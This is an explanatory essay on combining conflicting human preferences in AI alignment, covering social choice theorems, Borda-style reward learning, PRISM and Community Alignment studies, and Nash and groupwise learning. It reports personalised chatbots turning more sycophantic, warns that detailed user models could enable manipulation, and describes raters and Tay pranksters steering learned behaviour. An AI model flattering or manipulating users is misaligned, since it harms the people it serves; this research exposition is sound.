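*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines people's utilities as comparable exactly when they share a unit of measurement, as prices do when everyone quotes them in the same currency. The paper cites the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who in 1957 saw no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to relate their units. Money doesn't solve this problem, because £10 means less to a rich person than to a poor one.

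A common workaround is to rescale everyone's values to run from 0 to 1. One reason for doing so, given in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is that nobody can then outweigh the others by reporting enormous numbers. But this assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, even if one person is choosing a font and another a medicine.

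The table applies four rules to the example. A machine can also give A on some occasions and B on others, and two of the rules recommend such a mixture. The worst-off rule maximises the lowest average value that anyone receives. Nash welfare is the product of everyone's average values.

| Rule | With the values 1 and 10 | With everyone scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most choices won | A | A |
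| Highest average value | B | A |
| Best for the worst-off | A 91% of the time | A 50% of the time |
| Highest Nash welfare | A 60% of the time | A 60% of the time |

In the middle column, the worst-off rule mostly gives A because one B answer in every eleven is worth as much to the second group as the ten A answers are to the first. Nash welfare gives the same mixture in both columns, since multiplying one person's values by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged. But Nash welfare depends on where each person's zero is set, and choices reveal only differences in reward, so behaviour doesn't determine the zero either.

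### What pooled feedback computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a learner computes when it pools feedback from people who disagree. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's input "hidden context". Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the instructions the rater was following.

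A reward function fitted with the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Fitting adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed average. An option that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher reward.

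Suppose ten colleagues are choosing a drink for the office machine. Six prefer tea to coffee and coffee to chocolate. Four prefer coffee to chocolate and chocolate to tea.

| | Against tea | Against coffee | Against chocolate | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Coffee | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Chocolate | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most of the group prefers tea to coffee, and most prefers tea to chocolate, but the learner ranks coffee first. The fitted reward for coffee is about 0.31 higher than the one for tea, which implies that 58% of the group would pick coffee over tea, but only 40% would. Coffee ranks first because everyone prefers it to chocolate. If nobody had been asked about chocolate, tea would have ranked first.

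Some people would defend this result because nobody in the office ranks coffee last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. Critics answer that this also makes it favour bland options. Developers may also change the rule without meaning to. Many first reduce the ratings of each pair to a majority vote, which makes the learner rank options by how many head-to-head contests they win. This is the Copeland rule, which puts tea first.

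Training then magnifies small leads. In the standard formula, a chatbot's probability of giving an answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(strength × reward), then rescaled. With the strength at 10, a reward lead of 0.31 makes coffee about 20 times as likely as tea if the two started out equally likely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of analysing comparisons can always recover the average value, even with unlimited data. They imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme that helps poorer students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms students who need the grant. The Borda count depends on how each person ranks the options, so it gives little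 extra weight to very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

They tested their theory on a public set of chatbot ratings. Some raters had been told to pick the more helpful of two answers, and others the less harmful one. The learner was trained on their choices without the instructions. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

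| Ratings used for training | Type of reward | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | One number | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | One number | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | One number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Range, scored by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Range, scored near its bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last two rows, the learner estimated a range of possible values for each answer. An answer that one group of raters likes and another dislikes has a wide range, so it does badly when the score comes from the bottom of the range. Estimating a range helped only when the learner used it cautiously in this way. The range also helped reveal such disagreement. In another version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only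 53% when the researchers combined the two.

The hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, which the researchers knew about. Disagreements about religion or politics may not divide raters into such clear groups. The researchers also measured which answer the reward function scored higher, but did not train a chatbot on the result.

### Three theorems about combining preferences

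Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Three of its theorems are directly relevant to machines that learn preferences from a group.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's reward function must be a weighted sum of its members' reward functions, provided that the members and the group all maximise expected value and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. A machine that meets these conditions therefore has to use some set of weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and because the scale of each member's reward function is arbitrary, even equal weights have no fixed meaning.

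Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers rules that combine everyone's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, order any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid giving one person all the power. Pooled learning breaks the condition about pairs. In the office example, adding chocolate changes the order of tea and coffee. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use strengths of preference that can be compared between people, and it doesn't show that bad results will be common.

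Pooled learning can violate even the condition about unanimous preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that Ge and colleagues proved this for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. The same few weights have to fit every comparison, so the best overall fit can rank one answer above another even though every rater preferred the second. Ge and colleagues also found a method, based on the Copeland rule, for fitting such rewards, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) extends their work beyond weighted sums.

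Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any deterministic voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, either one voter always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A learner that turns people's feedback into one policy is a voting rule in this sense. The theorem doesn't cover how often misreporting helps, or whether people know enough about each other to do it well.

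In the office example, if three of the six tea drinkers falsely claim to like coffee least, coffee's Borda count falls from 70% to 55%, and tea wins with 60%.

### Games with several people

In an ordinary assistance game, the person gains by teaching the robot, because the two share a reward function. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to one robot and several people with different rewards. The robot maximises a combination of everyone's rewards, such as the total, but each person cares only about their own, so people can gain by misleading the robot.

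Honest people are also harder to serve as a group than individually. A robot that watches one person who never makes mistakes can find that person's best option and stick with it. With several people, it can know everyone's favourite option and still choose badly for ever, as in the example with answers A and B.

Under maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a person can benefit from exaggerating their preferences, because the robot chooses rewards that make its own behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ann and Bob each show a robot how to divide an eight-hour day between the house and the garden. Ann spends two hours in the garden. Bob would like the robot to spend five hours there, but if he demonstrates five, the average will be 3.5. If he spends all eight hours in the garden, the average will be five.

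In a simulated grid, Fickinger and colleagues found that honesty was a person's best strategy when their partner cared only about a feature that both of them valued, but not when the partner cared only about a feature that the person did not care about.

A follow-up of the same name by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proves that a computer can find the best exaggeration quickly, so nobody can rely on cheating being too difficult. Its real example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, pranksters took less than 24 hours to teach Tay to make racist comments, partly by sending extreme messages and partly by sending a lot of messages.

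The paper's remedy is to learn from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. Suppose three people vote on three options, the most popular option wins, and a lottery settles ties. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for this voter's second choice and the other for the third. If the first voter votes honestly, all three options tie, and the lottery is worth a third to that voter on average. If the voter instead votes for the second choice, it wins and is worth 0.4, so lying gains about 0.07.

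Now suppose that people vote by first taking an option for themselves, and that this counts as much as the robot's later choice. A voter who takes their second choice then loses 0.1 immediately, which is more than the 0.07 they gain later. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, across all possible preferences of this kind, the share of voters who could ever gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth. It falls to zero if people's own actions matter enough compared with the robot's.

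Chatbot raters lose nothing by giving false ratings. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody, including that rater. With k raters, any method under which nobody can gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average outcome for the raters. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method has to follow a single rater or choose between two fixed options, and either can serve almost everyone badly.

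Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the raters' estimated weights for each feature. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last one changes theirs to 50, the average jumps from 3 to 12 but the median stays at 3. This limits the effect of exaggeration, but the median would also stay at 3 if the last rater really did care ten times as much. They prove that a rater then gains little by lying, and that the result approaches the best average value as raters and data increase. The proof needs extra assumptions, including that the machine can adjust each feature independently of the others. It can't cover populations like the one with answers A and B, where the median person prefers A but B has the higher average value.

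Another approach is to offer people payments that depend on what they do. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) uses such payments to work out the utilities of several players in a repeated game, assuming only that the players learn from experience.

### How much people disagree

How much conflicting preferences matter depends on how widely people differ in what they want from a machine. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects. They scored up to four answers to their first message on a scale from 1 to 100 whose numbers they could not see.

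No chatbot suited everyone. In the American sample, the most popular one was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others. Rankings also varied by region, with one model ranking seven places lower among people in Asia than overall and another seven places higher among people in Africa. People's preferences differed even when their prompts matched, for example when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

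Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one chatbot for everybody. Samples of 100 white Americans chose chatbots that suited the American population slightly better on average than those chosen by representative samples of the same size, but people who weren't white were worse off. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white and Western, so the data may understate how much people disagree worldwide.

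In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday prompts and picked the best of four answers to each. Three of the answers were written to differ in values, for example between religious and secular advice. In every country, people's choices varied widely around a balanced middle.

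Researchers gave the same prompts to 21 chatbots. Almost all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The survey offered people deliberately different answers, so it may overstate how much they would disagree in ordinary use. The evidence that the chatbots' answers cover a narrow range is stronger, because nobody steered those answers.

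This narrowness limits what a model can learn about people's preferences. Someone who wants comfort from their faith after a bereavement can't show it by choosing among four secular answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They also had a language model pick the answers that best fitted a given value, then trained chatbots on its picks. Chatbots trained on ordinary answers expressed that value better than the original chatbots about half the time, no better than chance. Those trained on the varied answers did so about 70–90% of the time.

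Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly measure disagreement about the same answers, which they can't do with PRISM because each of its prompts had only one rater.

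### One answer for everyone

The simplest remedy for disagreement keeps one policy for all users but replaces pooled rewards with a better voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, without first scoring each answer. It looks for a mixture of answers that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture. In the office example, it would always serve tea. If there were three equal groups, and majorities preferred tea to coffee, coffee to chocolate and chocolate to tea, it would serve each drink a third of the time.

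Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that this method has the best possible guarantee about average value. They measure its distortion, which is the highest average value that any mixture could achieve divided by the average value that the learned mixture achieves, in the worst case. For Nash learning with unlimited data, the distortion is at most

(beta / 2) × (e^beta + 1) / (e^beta − 1)

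when everyone's values run from 0 to 1. With beta at 2, the best mixture is at most 1.31 times as good as the learned one, and with beta at 10 it is at most 5 times as good. The guarantee gets weaker as people become more accurate, because accurate choosers reveal less about how much they care. Standard training on pooled rewards does worse. When beta is large, its worst-case distortion is at least about beta, roughly double that of Nash learning.

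These guarantees apply to an average and do little for a minority. If users never make mistakes, Nash learning always gives answer A in the opening example, and the 40% who prefer B never get it. The guarantees also assume that everyone's values share the same range and the same beta, which requires a comparison between people that behaviour cannot provide.

A learner can instead keep several reward functions and give each a share of the decisions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a method by Halpern and colleagues that fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match how people divide on each comparison. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. A chatbot could then show several answers, or pick one reward function at random each time. This keeps the disagreement visible, but it may not satisfy a user who gets an answer meant for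 someone else.

### A reward function for each person

Chatbots can avoid much of the conflict by giving different people different answers. *PRISM-X* tested this by asking 530 people from the earlier PRISM study to compare four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One had learned from each person's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's pooled ratings. A third received a written description of the user before each conversation, and the fourth was the generic model.

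| Version | Picked as the best first answer | Rating compared with the generic model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each person's ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points. After whole conversations, people did not rank either trained version first significantly more often than the other, in the statistical sense. This may mean that people's tastes in chatbots overlap more than their opinions do. But the researchers trained a small model on ratings from two years earlier, typically with fewer than 20 comparisons from each person. People were also comparing the narrow sets of answers that Zhang and colleagues criticise, so the data may have contained few of the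 differences needed to learn a personal reward function.

The trained versions were also more sycophantic and acted more like friends, and people rated conversations with these traits higher. Both traits could harm users over time, so fitting each person's ratings more closely could serve them worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personal reward functions but accepts that a system with a detailed model of someone's values and weak points could manipulate them very effectively.

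Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from what users say or rate than to infer their preferences without asking, for example from chat history or psychological traits. The average acceptability was 74 out of 100 for the first kind of method and 53 for the second.

Most research on personalisation tests it on language models that play the users, and *PRISM-X* shows why that is risky. The researchers gave a language model each participant's profile and had it repeat the experiment. The model put the four versions in the same overall order as people did, but it identified a participant's own favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

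Training a policy for each group is a compromise between one policy for everyone and a separate one for each of hundreds of millions of people. But groups overlap. Someone can be both young and Brazilian, and with ten such groups there are up to 1,024 combinations, most with little data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that avoids learning each combination separately. It keeps a mixture of answers for every group, blends the mixtures of the groups that a user belongs to, and updates them after each comparison. The paper proves that every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and that the data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups.

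They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and scoring with other people's ratings. In the worst-served group, the best single mixture was on average 1.08 times as good as the method's, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning with one mixture for everyone. The method can beat a single policy only if the groups differ in taste. The scoring also relies on a rating of 8 meaning the same from everyone, and Kirk and colleagues warn that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

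### Putting the worst-off first

A developer who worries most about minorities could maximise the value that the worst-off group receives. This would protect the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, but it can give one group a veto. If one option gives 999 people a value of 1 and the last person 0, and another gives everyone 0.1, the rule picks the second. The rule also depends heavily on interpersonal comparison, because the learner has to know who is worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that people can manipulate an existing method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, by misreporting their preferences.

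Ordinary feedback cannot distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. If each person makes one comparison and the answers split evenly between A and B, everyone may be indifferent, or half may love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such cases apart under fairly mild conditions. For example, if each person answers the same question twice, people with strong preferences will give the same answer both times, while indifferent people will change their answer about half the time. Developers could therefore learn much more about minorities at little extra cost if they record which answers came from the same person.

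Better data about people's preferences would not settle which rule to use for combining them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging, seeking consensus, protecting the worst-off, choosing at random and letting users decide each express a different moral priority. It asks researchers to report which preferences a system refuses to serve, who set that limit, and whether it burdens some groups more than others. Learning a separate reward function for each person postpones the choice of rule when people can have different outcomes, such as different answers from a chatbot, but not when they must share one, such as the temperature of a room.
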